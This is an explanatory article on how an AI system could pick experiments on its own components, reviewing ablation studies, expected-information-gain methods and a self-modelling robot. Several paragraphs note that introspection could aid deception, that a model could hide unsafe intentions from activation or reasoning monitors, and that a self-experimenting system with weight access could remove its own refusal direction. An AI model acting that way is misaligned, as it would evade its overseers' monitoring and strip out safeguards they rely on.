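# How an AI system should choose experiments on itself: information, decisions, cost and safety

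## What it means for an AI system to experiment on itself

A self-experiment is a deliberate change that an AI system makes to part of itself to learn what the change does. For example, a small neural network with 24 internal units could run on a batch of inputs and record its outputs, then switch off units 3 and 17, run on the same inputs again and measure how much the outputs change. If they hardly change, the network has learned one fact about how it works from one extra run. It could switch off any of the 275 other pairs next, but if it has time to test only perhaps fifty of them, it needs a rule for choosing the next one.

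Researchers already run such tests on networks from the outside. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, an analyst removes or overwrites an internal component and observes how the output changes. Only the analyst learns from the result. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) used the results to train the system's own predictor, then tested whether it could forecast the effects of untried changes. The predictor learned well from changes picked at random. A hand-made rule meant to pick more informative changes did no better, and how to pick them remains an open question.

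### Terms and notation

Write the system's components as s₁ to sₘ. An intervention, I, is a change to one or more of them: switching off s₃, switching off s₃ and s₁₇ together, putting s₅ in the place of s₉. The inputs stay as they were. The consequence, c(I), is the measured difference in behaviour between the intact system and the changed one, and somebody has to fix the yardstick beforehand. The network in Tomaszewski's main experiments outputs a probability, so the yardstick there is the mean squared change in that probability over a set of inputs, divided by how much the intact network's output varies across those inputs:

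c(I) = mean[(p₀(x) − p_I(x))²] / Var[p₀(x)]

Here p₀(x) is the intact network's output for input x, and p_I(x) is its output after the intervention. A score of 0 means the outputs did not change. An intervention that left the network giving its own average answer to every input would score 1. Computing c(I) doesn't require the correct answers, which suits a system working alone, but it measures how much the behaviour changed, not whether it got worse.

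Each completed experiment yields a pair (I, c(I)), an intervention and its consequence, and the pairs so far make up the experience set, E. The system fits a self-model to E. The self-model is a learned predictor that takes a description of any intervention and estimates its consequence. Its main test is whether it gives usable estimates for interventions the system hasn't tried. For example, if the system has intervened on units 3 and 17 together but never on units 3 and 18, a record of past results covers only the first intervention, while the self-model must also estimate the consequence of the second.

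The budget, B, caps the number of experiments or the compute they may use. An acquisition policy is the rule that takes E and returns the next intervention from the allowed set. Random selection ignores E and gives every allowed intervention the same chance. It is the baseline for every other policy, and it is harder to beat than it sounds because random draws spread over the whole space, while a clever rule may keep returning to one part of it.

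### Why the system has to choose

If the effects of switching off units added up, 24 tests would be enough. The system would switch off each unit once, and the effect of losing any two would be the sum of their single effects. Many pairs behave roughly like this, but for the others, single-unit tests don't accurately predict the combined effect.

Suppose two units back each other up. Switching off either one scores 0, and switching off both scores 0.4. This is redundancy, and single tests cannot tell the pair from two units that do nothing. Now suppose two other units contribute only when both are working. Losing either scores 0.4, and losing both also scores 0.4, since the whole contribution had already gone. This is synergy, and in single tests the pair looks like two units that each matter on their own. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects exposes both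 cases:

J = c(both) − c(first) − c(second)

It is +0.4 for the redundant pair and −0.4 for the synergistic one. The system must run the joint test to compute it.

A network with 24 components has 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. Triples have to be tested too because a three-way backup can be detected only when all three members are off. Substitutions, in which one component takes another's place, add 552 candidates because the direction matters. Testing every pair is still feasible in a network this small. A network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, which would take nineteen months to test at one second each, and about 167 billion triples. Nearly all of such a system's beliefs about its own interactions will therefore be predictions from a small sample, which the acquisition policy selects.

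### Why test, when the system could simply report

A language model can describe itself in words, so asking it looks like an obvious shortcut.

The evidence that such answers reflect what goes on inside the model is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added activation patterns for known concepts to the internal state of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at a well-chosen layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the ability in open models too, with no false alarms under the standard prompt. They traced it to a circuit that is absent before post-training, the stage that turns a raw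 text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect a disturbance but cannot identify its content. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that four open models often mistook a leading prompt for a tampered internal state, even when told to distinguish the two. They also revisited a test in which models predict labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. Evidence that models can introspect on their ordinary knowledge is also mixed. Binder and colleagues had reported that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour does so better than a different model trained on the same facts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that two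 different models differ in more than their access to themselves. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting point, and found that a model's stated judgements about grammar and likely next words tracked its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

Training may be part of the reason. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that language models never observe their own internal states while they learn, so they get no practice at reporting, for example, which of their specialised sub-networks handled a given word. Geiping also reports that they can learn to do this when training supplies the true answers. The information may be present even when a model fails to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the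 internal processing of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints, and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the activations identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Moving the disturbance from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the model's score to 37.7%. A poor report is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, and accuracy at one setting is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

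Even if an AI system reported its own state more accurately, its reports would not show what would happen if the system were different. A person can feel exactly where their knee is and have no idea how they would walk without it. To find out, someone has to make the change, as in a self-experiment, or predict from changes already made. A self-experiment gives a measurement that others can repeat, but it can miss a unit that matters only for rare inputs, because that unit will score close to zero on any batch without them.

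### Bodies, components and code

The idea of a machine that learns about itself by acting appeared in robotics before it appeared in language modelling. A robot sends commands to its joints, reads its sensors and infers a model of its body's shape. Since at least 2006, roboticists have used such self-models to let damaged robots recover. Each intervention is a movement, which takes time, and a badly chosen movement can break something.

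A network's components are relatively easy to experiment on. The allowed interventions form a finite list, the same test can be repeated on the same inputs, and temporarily switching off a component has no lasting effect if nothing else changes before it is switched back on.

Of the three objects, an agent's own code has the least clearly defined set of possible experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that builds its prompts, calls its tools and manages its state. An agent with permission to edit files could rewrite part of that harness, rerun a set of tasks and compare the scores, which is roughly what self-improving coding agents do. We can pick at random from 276 pairs of units, but nobody can list every possible code edit, so a random edit is undefined until someone specifies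 a program that proposes edits. The choice of that program then determines much of what gets tested. An edit that is kept may also change the code that proposes the next one.

### Experimenter, subject and instrument in one system

When an AI system experiments on itself, it is the experimenter, the subject and the measuring instrument. In a chemistry laboratory these are separate, so spoiling the sample does not damage the scales. But if an AI system switches off a component that also helps to compute or store the measurement, the measurement goes wrong, and the system may have no working component left that can detect the error.

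Results also go out of date, because a system that learns from an experiment by changing its own weights is no longer quite the system it measured. Geiping encounters this problem when training models to report on themselves. A model trained on labels that describe an earlier version of itself can only learn to guess from the visible text, so the training has to use fresh measurements of the current version.

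An AI system would also spoil an experiment on itself if it could steer its own activation readings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having four open models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 rounds. Each round, the models received a score computed from their internal activations and were asked to raise it. They gained little control, and the results were inconsistent across models and datasets. Lindsey, however, found that Claude models represent a word more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. The two results are compatible because Lindsey's instructions named the target, while the neurofeedback models had to discover it. A model that doesn't know what is being measured therefore seems fairly unlikely to be able to steer its activation readings, at least among models of this kind.

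One remedy is to keep the self-model separate from the network being experimented on. In Tomaszewski's synthetic experiments, the self-model was a conventional regression program fitted alongside the network, so switching off units in the network could not harm it. This keeps the measurements clean, but the system is then experimenting on "itself" only in a weak sense. A system that kept its self-model in the same weights it was experimenting on would lack this protection.

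### What the choice has to weigh

Tomaszewski lists four considerations for a mature acquisition policy: information, decision relevance, cost and safety. An experiment is informative insofar as its result would reduce uncertainty about how the system works. It is relevant to a decision if some possible result would change what the system or its operator does next. Its cost is the compute and time it uses and any service it interrupts. Its safety depends on how likely it is to do harm, how bad that harm would be and whether anyone could undo it.

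An experiment can be informative without being useful for a decision or safe to run. The joint effect of two units may be highly uncertain, so testing it would provide information, but the result won't affect the operator's decision if they intend to keep both units regardless. A test of the components that make a system respond to a shutdown command could provide information relevant to a decision and use few resources, but still be very dangerous to run on a live system.

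Safety also depends on how the system uses what it learns about itself. Self-knowledge could help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A system that knows itself could warn that a component has lost its backup, and Macar and colleagues hope that introspective models could tell people about their beliefs, goals and uncertainties without anyone having to reverse-engineer them. Lindsey also thinks introspection could make models more transparent but adds, more speculatively, that introspective awareness might help a model deceive. Control over internal states would increase the risk, since Aoki and colleagues note that a model with such control could hide unsafe intentions from monitors that read its reasoning or its activations.

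Self-knowledge also makes self-modification easier, because a system that can predict what each of its parts does can choose which part to alter. Macar and colleagues give an example in which human researchers made the change. To test whether trained refusals were suppressing the models' reports of injected concepts, they removed the direction that carries refusal behaviour from Gemma 3 27B's activations. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers needed to know where that direction lay and have access to the model's internals. A system that had located the direction through self-experiments and could write to its own weights could do the same.

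## What random self-experiments taught a network in the 2026 study

Tomaszewski's preprint of August 2026 describes three experiments on a small network and earlier work on repairing image classifiers. The experimenter knew the network's internal organisation, but this information was not given to the learner. The preprint has a single author, and nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of it by early October 2026. But the procedure was careful. Tomaszewski fixed the hypotheses, sample sizes and statistical tests before the main runs, reported failures as well as successes, and supplied the code.

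### A network with known parts

Tomaszewski designed the network so that each of its 24 components has a definite role. Three are critical, meaning each makes a large contribution that no other component supplies. Another twelve form three redundant pairs and three synergistic pairs. Four more form two pairs, each with a working component and a standby copy that restores the lost function if the learner substitutes it for the original. Of the remaining five, three contribute weakly and two contribute nothing.

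The learner had no access to these roles. It worked with 24 anonymous units, reshuffled for every run, so the unit called U07 could be critical in one run and idle in another. It could use the wiring, the units' activity on sample inputs and the results of switching units off. Tomaszewski computed each consequence over 12,000 inputs.

Tomaszewski ran the held-out interventions only after the self-model was final and its predictions were recorded, so a good prediction could not come from a leaked result. This test was stricter than the usual one in machine learning, where researchers hide some existing data from a model and later check its predictions against them.

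### Experiment A: redundancy found, synergy missed

In Experiment A, the learner switched off each of the 24 units alone, then tested 56 pairs and eight substitutions. Tomaszewski ran it 20 times, each with a different random seed and its own shuffled names. In every run, the learner had no access to one redundant pair, one synergistic pair, one replaceable component, a quarter of the remaining pairs and half of the possible substitutions.

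Finding the critical units was easy. The self-model ranked them perfectly, but so did several simpler methods, including one that used only the size of the connection weights. Finding redundant pairs was a better test because each unit in such a pair looks unimportant on its own.

Tomaszewski used average precision to measure how well each method identified the redundant pairs. The score ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that every redundant pair ranked above every other pair. The self-model scored 0.541. An additive rule, which predicts the effect of losing two units by adding the effects of losing each one alone, scored 0.011.

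The additive rule predicts J = 0 for every pair, so it cannot rank them and could hardly have scored higher. Three of the 276 pairs are redundant, so a ranking with no information would score about 3/276, or 0.01087, which is exactly the rule's score. The self-model's score of 0.541 still reflects real knowledge, but the match with 3/276 suggests that the scoring covered all the pairs, including some the learner had already tested.

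The self-model did much worse on synergy. Its average precision was 0.016, statistically indistinguishable from the additive rule's 0.011. Across the 20 runs, it predicted the correct sign of J for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs but only 18.3% of the synergistic ones, where guessing would have got about half right. It seems to have been biased towards positive J for both kinds of pair, which makes the 58 out of 60 less impressive. Tomaszewski leaves open whether the failure came from how the self-model describes pairs, the regression program, the sample of tests or the consequence measure itself.

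Tomaszewski also measured how far each method's predictions were from the true consequences of the held-out interventions:

| Method | Mean error, all held-out interventions | Mean error, held-out interacting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adding single effects | 0.0039 | 0.0538 |
| Self-model trained on single tests only | 0.0410 | 0.0208 |
| Self-model trained on single and pair tests | 0.0268 | 0.0278 |

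Simple addition had by far the lowest overall error because most of the held-out pairs were close to additive. It failed on the pairs that interacted, where both self-models did better. But the self-model without any pair tests did best on those pairs, so the improvement is hard to attribute to pair testing. A self-model with little information may make middling predictions for everything, which would be less wrong than addition when two units back each other up.

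### Experiment B: more random tests, better predictions

Experiment B is the main evidence that the network learned from random self-experiments. In Experiment A, the pairs were chosen largely by wiring, activity and single-unit effects. In Experiment B, Tomaszewski gave every learner all 24 single-unit results and varied only the number of pair tests: 4, 8, 14, 28 or 56. The pairs were put in a random order for each run, and each larger budget included all the pairs in the smaller ones.

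The self-model was a set of boosted decision trees, a standard regression method in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Tomaszewski refitted the self-model from scratch at every budget and tested it on the same held-out pairs each time.

Over 30 seeds, the mean error fell from 0.0335 with 4 pairs to 0.0148 with 56, and it fell in 29 of the 30 runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the self-model puts the held-out pairs in the right order of damage, rose from 0.629 to 0.883. Twenty runs made at least half of their improvement by the 14th pair, but fifteen needed all 56 to get within 10% of their best improvement. So learning had not clearly levelled off by the time the learner had tested a fifth of all pairs.

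The improvement is probably weak evidence that the self-model learned about interactions. Only six of the 276 pairs are redundant or synergistic by design, and Tomaszewski always held back two of those. On average, 56 random draws would include fewer than one of the other four, so most of what the self-model learned must have concerned ordinary pairs. The error on the deliberately held-out interacting pairs also fell as the budget grew, but the trend was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.077), which fits this reading.

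Even on ordinary pairs, the self-model's final error was 0.0148, nearly four times the error of simple addition in Experiment A, which used a similar but not identical set of held-out interventions. Training the self-model to predict only how results differed from addition's predictions might have required far fewer tests, but Tomaszewski did not try this.

### The informed rule

Tomaszewski also compared random selection with a rule meant to pick more informative pairs. The rule gave each pair a score before any pair tests had taken place and then worked down the list:

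score(i, j) = 0.40 × wiring similarity + 0.25 × activation correlation + 0.20 × combined single effects + 0.15 × chance

The score ignores the sign of the correlation, so two units that always move in opposite directions score as highly as two that move together. Suppose each ingredient runs from 0 to 1 and the chance term is 0.5 for two pairs of units. A pair with similar wiring (0.9), correlated activity (0.8) and small single effects (0.1) would score 0.655. A pair with little in common (0.1 and 0.1) and large single effects (0.9) would score 0.32. Under this rule, the similar pair would be tested first, which seems sensible if the aim is to find backups.

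The informed rule did worse than random selection. Tomaszewski plotted the prediction error against the logarithm of the budget and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area means faster learning. The informed rule's area was 0.00709 larger on average, and the rule was often worse at small budgets especially. The size of this penalty depends on how Tomaszewski scaled the area. If it is a plain sum over the 3.8 doublings between 4 and 56 pairs, the rule added about 0.002 to the error at a typical budget; if it is an average, the rule added about 0.007, which would be large next to errors of 0.015 to 0.034.

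The comparison was a secondary test of whether the rule improved on random selection, and there was no sign that it did (adjusted p-value of about 1). The test wasn't designed to show that the rule is generally harmful.

### Why the rule failed, and how much that proves

Tomaszewski's explanation is that favouring pairs that seem informative can distort the training data. If the learner mostly tests lookalikes, the self-model is trained on few ordinary pairs, which make up most of the final test. Random selection produces a training sample that resembles the test.

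Interacting pairs are so rare that the average error would depend mainly on the ordinary pairs, even if the informed rule had found every interacting pair it was allowed to test and the self-model had predicted all similar pairs perfectly. An operator who wanted to know which components have lost their backups would care about the interacting pairs, which barely affect this average.

Experiment A hints that the rule may have been better at finding backups than at lowering the average error. Tomaszewski used the same four ingredients there to choose the pair tests, with 40% for pairs with overlapping wiring, 25% for correlated activity, 20% for large single effects and 15% for random pairs. The self-model trained on those tests ranked redundant pairs well. But Experiment A had no matching learner trained on randomly chosen pairs, so it can't show whether the selection was responsible.

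One weakness of the informed rule was that it never used the results of its pair tests and took the next pair on its list. If switching off units 3 and 17 together revealed a strong backup, an adaptive policy could then test other units wired in the same way, or stop testing that kind of pair because the self-model could now predict the result.

Tomaszewski's rule also did not measure uncertainty. It gave a high score to a pair of similar units even if the learner had already tested ten pairs just like it. A policy based on expected information gain would instead estimate how much each result was likely to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

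The term for single effects may even have made redundancy harder to find. It lowers the score of redundant units because their single effects are small. It also raises the score of two critical units, but their joint effect is often close to the sum of their single effects, so the learner learns little about interactions from testing them together.

Choosing pairs from measurements of the intact network has another problem. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the result of a single test, even combined with a component's activity and gradient (how strongly a small change in it would affect the output), is not always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. The proof does not fully cover Tomaszewski's rule, which also compared the wiring and activity of two units.

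They demonstrated this in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, normally write the correct name. Removing them changed the model's preference for that name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads took over. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

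To find the backups, Gong and colleagues first removed the three main heads and then tested every other head, looking for those whose removal now mattered more than before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of candidate heads, so the method needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. This is a good example of an earlier finding guiding later experiments, although a human analyst had to supply the three main heads.

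The low share of interacting pairs is also a result of Tomaszewski's design, and parts of real networks can be very different. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examined four early processing blocks in GPT-2 small that help it complete a range of years with a later year. Replacing one block's output with its average lowered the model's preference for a correct answer by 0.374, and replacing another's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

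All six pairs of these blocks interacted. Two interactions were positive, like those of Tomaszewski's redundant pairs, and four were negative. We would expect a negative interaction when one block feeds another, because removing the first already takes away part of what the second needs. Researchers had already linked these large blocks to one task, so the result doesn't show what share of pairs interact in a whole model. But if such chains are common, the self-model's failure on synergy, which also has a negative sign, would matter more in a real network than it did in the synthetic one.

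Tomaszewski's result is therefore evidence against one fixed formula for choosing experiments, judged by average error in a network where interactions are rare. It is only weak evidence against informed selection in general. *ATLAS* (2026) found that selecting experiments by expected information gain required about a tenth as many as random selection to learn how simulated reinforcement-learning agents work, although the modeller was studying other systems rather than itself.

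### Experiment C: using the self-model to make decisions

A self-model can predict well on average and still be of little use for a decision. In Experiment C, Tomaszewski therefore had the learner choose which of six pairs of units to switch off temporarily, with the aim of affecting the network's behaviour as little as possible. The learner made nine such choices in each of 30 runs. It had already tested all 24 single units and 56 random pairs, but none of the pairs it was choosing from.

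Tomaszewski measured regret on a scale where 0 means the learner chose the best of the six pairs and 1 means it chose the worst. A learner that had the self-model but ignored it and chose at random had an average regret of 0.383. When the same learner followed the self-model's predictions, its regret fell to 0.261. Only the use of the predictions changed, so this is good evidence that they improved the choices.

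A third learner added up its stored single-unit results for each pair and chose the pair with the lowest total. Its regret was 0.286. The self-model's regret was 0.024 lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 0.075 lower to 0.030 higher). The additive learner picked the best pair more often, in 33% of cases compared with 27% for the self-model.

The averages hide large differences between types of decision. Three of the nine choices depended on redundancy, three on synergy, and three were ordinary:

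| Type of decision | Regret with the self-model | Regret with addition |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy matters | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Synergy matters | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All | 0.261 | 0.286 |

Adding the separate effects of removing each part makes a redundant pair look safe to remove together, a mistake that the self-model almost always avoided. On ordinary decisions, addition was nearly perfect, and the self-model's errors led to worse choices. When two parts work in synergy, addition overestimates the damage from removing both, so using it can mean missing a pair that could be switched off with little damage. The self-model did no better in these cases.

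Which method does better overall depends on the mix of decisions. Tomaszewski gave each type equal weight, but a system that mostly faced ordinary decisions would do better with addition. A system that could tell which type it faced could use the self-model for redundancy and addition for the rest. On these figures, its average regret would be 0.18, well below that of either method alone. Tomaszewski suggests such switching for practical systems but did not test it. The system would have to recognise a redundancy problem before seeing the joint result, which is much of the difficulty.

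To check whether the pair results themselves mattered in Experiment C, Tomaszewski shuffled the 56 consequences among the 56 pairs, attaching the same numbers to the wrong experiments. The self-model's error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, and the correctly trained self-model was better in all 30 runs. This shows that the self-model used the connection between each intervention and its consequence. However, the increase in error is a poor measure of how much the pair tests are worth, because false data can itself increase the error. In Experiment B, a self-model with only four correct pair results had an error of 0.034, less than half that of the self-model with 56 shuffled ones.

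### Repairing image classifiers

Before the synthetic experiments, Tomaszewski had tried a related method on networks trained to classify images. The method duplicated some of a network's components to make it more resistant to later damage. At each of seven points, the system made four reversible trial repairs. One version learned from the trials to predict the value of repairs it had not tried, while the other chose the best repair it had tried. The trial repairs were chosen at random, balanced across layers, so this work also did not test a better way of choosing experiments.

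On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, prediction helped slightly. After damage, the networks that used it were on average 0.55 percentage points more accurate than those that used direct search, and they were more accurate in 31 of 35 runs.

The advantage over direct search disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with a different type of network. Over 82 runs, the difference was 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.37. The predictions were still fairly accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted and actual value of repairs, compared with 0.85 on Fashion-MNIST. The system had never tried about 79% of the repairs it chose, so it could generalise from its trials.

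Dropout, a standard and much simpler method, did better than both. It switches off random units during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. After damage, the CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than those with the learned repairs.

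## Choosing experiments by expected information gain

Instead of using Tomaszewski's informed rule, an AI system could score each experiment by its expected information gain, a measure the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. Computing it requires a self-model whose output includes its uncertainty, but the one in Tomaszewski's study produced only a single number for each intervention.

### Self-models that state their uncertainty

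Suppose a self-model predicts that switching off units 3 and 17 together will score 0.2. If the system has tested many similar pairs, it may be almost certain that the true score is between 0.18 and 0.22. If it has tested none, anything from 0 to 0.4 may be plausible. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the system can expect to learn far more from the test in the second case.

A Bayesian self-model expresses this difference directly. It represents the unknown facts about the system, such as the strength of each unit and each interaction, as parameters θ, and assigns a probability to every possible set of values. The designer has to supply a prior, which gives these probabilities before any experiment, and a likelihood, p(c | θ, I), which gives the probability of each consequence c of intervention I if θ were true (Foster, 2021, *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches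 to Bayesian Experimental Design*). Bayes' rule updates the probabilities after every test.

A Gaussian process models the consequences of interventions directly, without a list of parameters. The designer chooses a function that measures how similar any two interventions are, on the assumption that similar interventions have similar consequences. Testing the pair of units 3 and 17 then narrows the estimates for pairs with similar wiring and hardly changes the estimates for other pairs. The model gives a mean and a variance for every untried intervention.

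The simplest option is an ensemble, a group of self-models that the system fits from different starting points or on different samples of its past results. The system is uncertain where their predictions are far apart. Refitting Tomaszewski's decision trees twenty times on resampled data would have produced an ensemble. But the spread of an ensemble's predictions is only a proxy for its error, because all twenty models can make the same wrong prediction.

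### When old results stop being true

Foster's framework assumes that θ stays the same throughout a series of experiments. Switching a unit off and on again is compatible with this assumption, but a permanent change is not.

Suppose units 3 and 17 back each other up. The experience set records a score of 0 for losing either one and 0.4 for losing both. The system now deletes unit 17 to save compute, which does no harm. Switching off unit 3 alone would now score 0.4, even though unit 3 hasn't changed, but the experience set still records a score of 0. If the system relied on this outdated result and deleted unit 3 as well, it would lose the function that both units performed.

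Discarding all earlier results after every kept change would be safe but wasteful, because some can be reinterpreted. For example, the old joint test of units 3 and 17 now gives the effect of losing unit 3 alone, because deleting unit 17 didn't change the outputs. If the system can't reinterpret a result this way, it can keep the old estimate and widen the uncertainty around it, especially for components that interact with the changed one. Foster also describes models in which a result may depend on earlier experiments, so a self-model could take the record of kept changes as one of its inputs.

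### Two ways to write the same score

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible values of θ have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus the entropy that the system expects to have after seeing the result:

EIG(I) = H[θ | E] − average over c of H[θ | E, I, c]

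The system has to choose an experiment before it sees the result, so it averages the information gain over all possible results, weighting each by its probability under the self-model.

For example, suppose that two units each scored 0 when tested alone and are equally likely to be a redundant pair or two idle units. The uncertainty is 1 bit. Repeating a single-unit test would provide 0 bits of information, since the result would be 0 under either explanation. A perfectly reliable joint test would provide the full 1 bit. If the joint test pointed to the wrong explanation 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain on average, so the test would provide 0.53 bits.

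The value of a test also depends on how likely the explanations were beforehand. In Tomaszewski's network, only 1.1% of pairs are redundant. A learner that knew only this share would have just 0.087 bits of uncertainty about whether a given pair was redundant, and the test with a 10% error rate would provide 0.027 bits on average. A learner looking for redundancy would therefore start with pairs for which it already had some evidence of it. If the test indicated redundancy in a pair without such evidence, the probability that the pair was redundant would rise from 1.1% to 9%, and the entropy from 0.087 bits to 0.44. A surprising result can thus increase a system's uncertainty, although averaged over all possible results, uncertainty never increases.

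The same score can also be written in terms of the result instead of the parameters:

EIG(I) = H[c | I, E] − average over θ of H[c | I, θ]

The first term is the total uncertainty about what the test will show. The second is the uncertainty due to noise, which would remain even if the system knew θ exactly. For the ordinary pair, the total uncertainty is 0.496 bits and noise accounts for 0.469, which again leaves 0.027.

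Subtracting the noise matters because some results would be hard to predict even for a system that knew itself perfectly. Scores vary slightly between runs when each run draws a small batch of inputs or the model samples its outputs at random. A policy that always chose the least predictable test would keep returning to the noisiest one, because repeating a test doesn't make it less noisy. If every test is equally noisy, the second term is constant and, as Foster notes, choosing the test with the least predictable result is the same as maximising the expected information gain.

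The division between noise and ignorance depends on the self-model. Foster points out that a more powerful model may explain variation that a weaker one treats as noise. Suppose a unit matters only when one input is large. Its score would vary from batch to batch, and a self-model that ignores the inputs would treat this variation as noise. The policy would then test the unit too little, even though there was more to learn about it.

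### The Gaussian case

The score has a simple formula if the uncertainty about the true consequence and the noise are both Gaussian. A Gaussian with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v). The variance of the result is the model variance, which reflects the system's ignorance, plus the noise variance. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives:

EIG(I) = ½ log₂(1 + model variance / noise variance)

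Ratios of 4, 1 and 0.25 give 1.16, 0.5 and 0.16 bits. Suppose one test has a total variance of 10, of which 9 is noise, and another has a total variance of 2, of which 0.4 is noise. The first test's result is much harder to predict, but the test gives only 0.08 bits, while the second test gives 1.16.

Repeating a test becomes less valuable each time. If the ratio is 4 at the start, three runs of the same test are worth 1.16, 0.42 and 0.27 bits, so the policy will usually switch to a different test after one or two runs. The formula also raises the value of retesting when a change to the system makes an old result less certain. If the ratio for some intervention has fallen to 0.25, and a change the system keeps adds four times the noise variance to its uncertainty, the value of retesting rises from 0.16 to 1.20 bits.

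A network usually gives the same outputs when it runs twice on the same inputs. The noise variance is then zero, so every untried test is infinitely informative under the formula. The designer can instead set a minimum noise level, such as the error from using a sample of inputs rather than all of them, or the smallest difference that matters.

In a linear Gaussian model, as Foster shows, the uncertainty that remains after a test does not depend on the result. The same is true of a Gaussian process with a fixed similarity function. An AI system using such a model could therefore choose all its experiments in advance. Its policy would be no more adaptive than Tomaszewski's informed rule, though it would at least avoid testing ten near-identical pairs. The policy becomes adaptive only if the results also change the similarity function, for example by showing that wiring is a poor guide to which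 units interact.

### Estimating the score

Most self-models have no such formula, so the system has to estimate the score. The quickest way is to use an ensemble. Each member predicts the consequence of a candidate intervention, and the variance between their predictions replaces the model variance. The system can estimate the noise by repeating a few tests on different batches.

Suppose five members predict 0.02, 0.05, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.41 for a joint test. The variance of these predictions is 0.031. If the noise variance is 0.0025 (a typical error of 0.05), the Gaussian formula gives 1.9 bits. But the predictions fall into two groups, and the test will mostly show which group is right, which provides only about 1 bit. With Gaussian noise, the formula is exact when the uncertainty is bell-shaped and too high otherwise, so it can rank a simple either-or question above a test that would give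 the system more information.

Nested Monte Carlo makes no such assumption about shape. The system draws one set of parameters from its current beliefs, simulates the experiment's result and calculates the result's probability under those parameters. It then draws many more sets and averages the result's probability over them. Dividing the first probability by this average and taking the logarithm shows how much better the result fits the parameters that produced it than the system's beliefs as a whole. The average of this logarithm over many simulated results estimates the expected information gain.

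The nesting requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 simulated results and 1,000 further draws for each, scoring one intervention takes a million likelihood evaluations, and scoring all 276 pairs takes 276 million. These evaluations run the self-model, not the network, so the method makes sense when running the self-model takes much less computation than running the experiment.

The estimate is also biased. If the inner draws miss the parameters that explain a result well, the result looks more surprising than it should, and the estimated information is too high. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2024) describes a way to bracket the true value. Leaving the original parameters out of the inner average gives an estimate that is too high on average, and including them gives one that is too low. The low estimate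 can't exceed the logarithm of the number of draws, or about 10 bits for 1,000 draws. If one experiment's low estimate is above another's high estimate, the system can stop computing and choose the first experiment.

### The robot that tested its own body

The best-known test of this idea on a self-modelling machine dates from 2006. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and had it work out how its own parts fitted together. The robot could learn about its body only by moving its joints and sensing how far its main body tilted.

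The robot began with a random action. A search program then produced 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way as the robot. The program looked for the action that would make the tilts of the 15 simulated bodies differ most. The robot carried out that action, and the program revised the candidates to fit all the results so far. After 16 actions, the program kept the most accurate candidate and used it to find a way of walking.

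*Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*, Bongard's follow-up with the same kind of robot, gives the details of the disagreement score. The robot had 36 possible actions, which turned one or two joints downward and the rest upward. An action scored highly if the simulated bodies differed in how far they tilted sideways and forwards. Bongard subtracted a penalty for "dangerous" actions, such as balancing on two upper legs, because even a nearly correct simulation may tilt quite differently from the real robot during them. Disagreement about such an action is therefore weak evidence of how the parts fit together. The penalty partly replaces the noise term that expected information gain includes and a plain disagreement score lacks.

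The 2006 study compared this policy with two that used random actions. One carried out 16 random actions and then fitted its self-models to all the results at once. The other alternated between acting and modelling, like the main method, but picked each action at random. All three used 16 actions and about 250,000 simulations per run, with 30 runs each:

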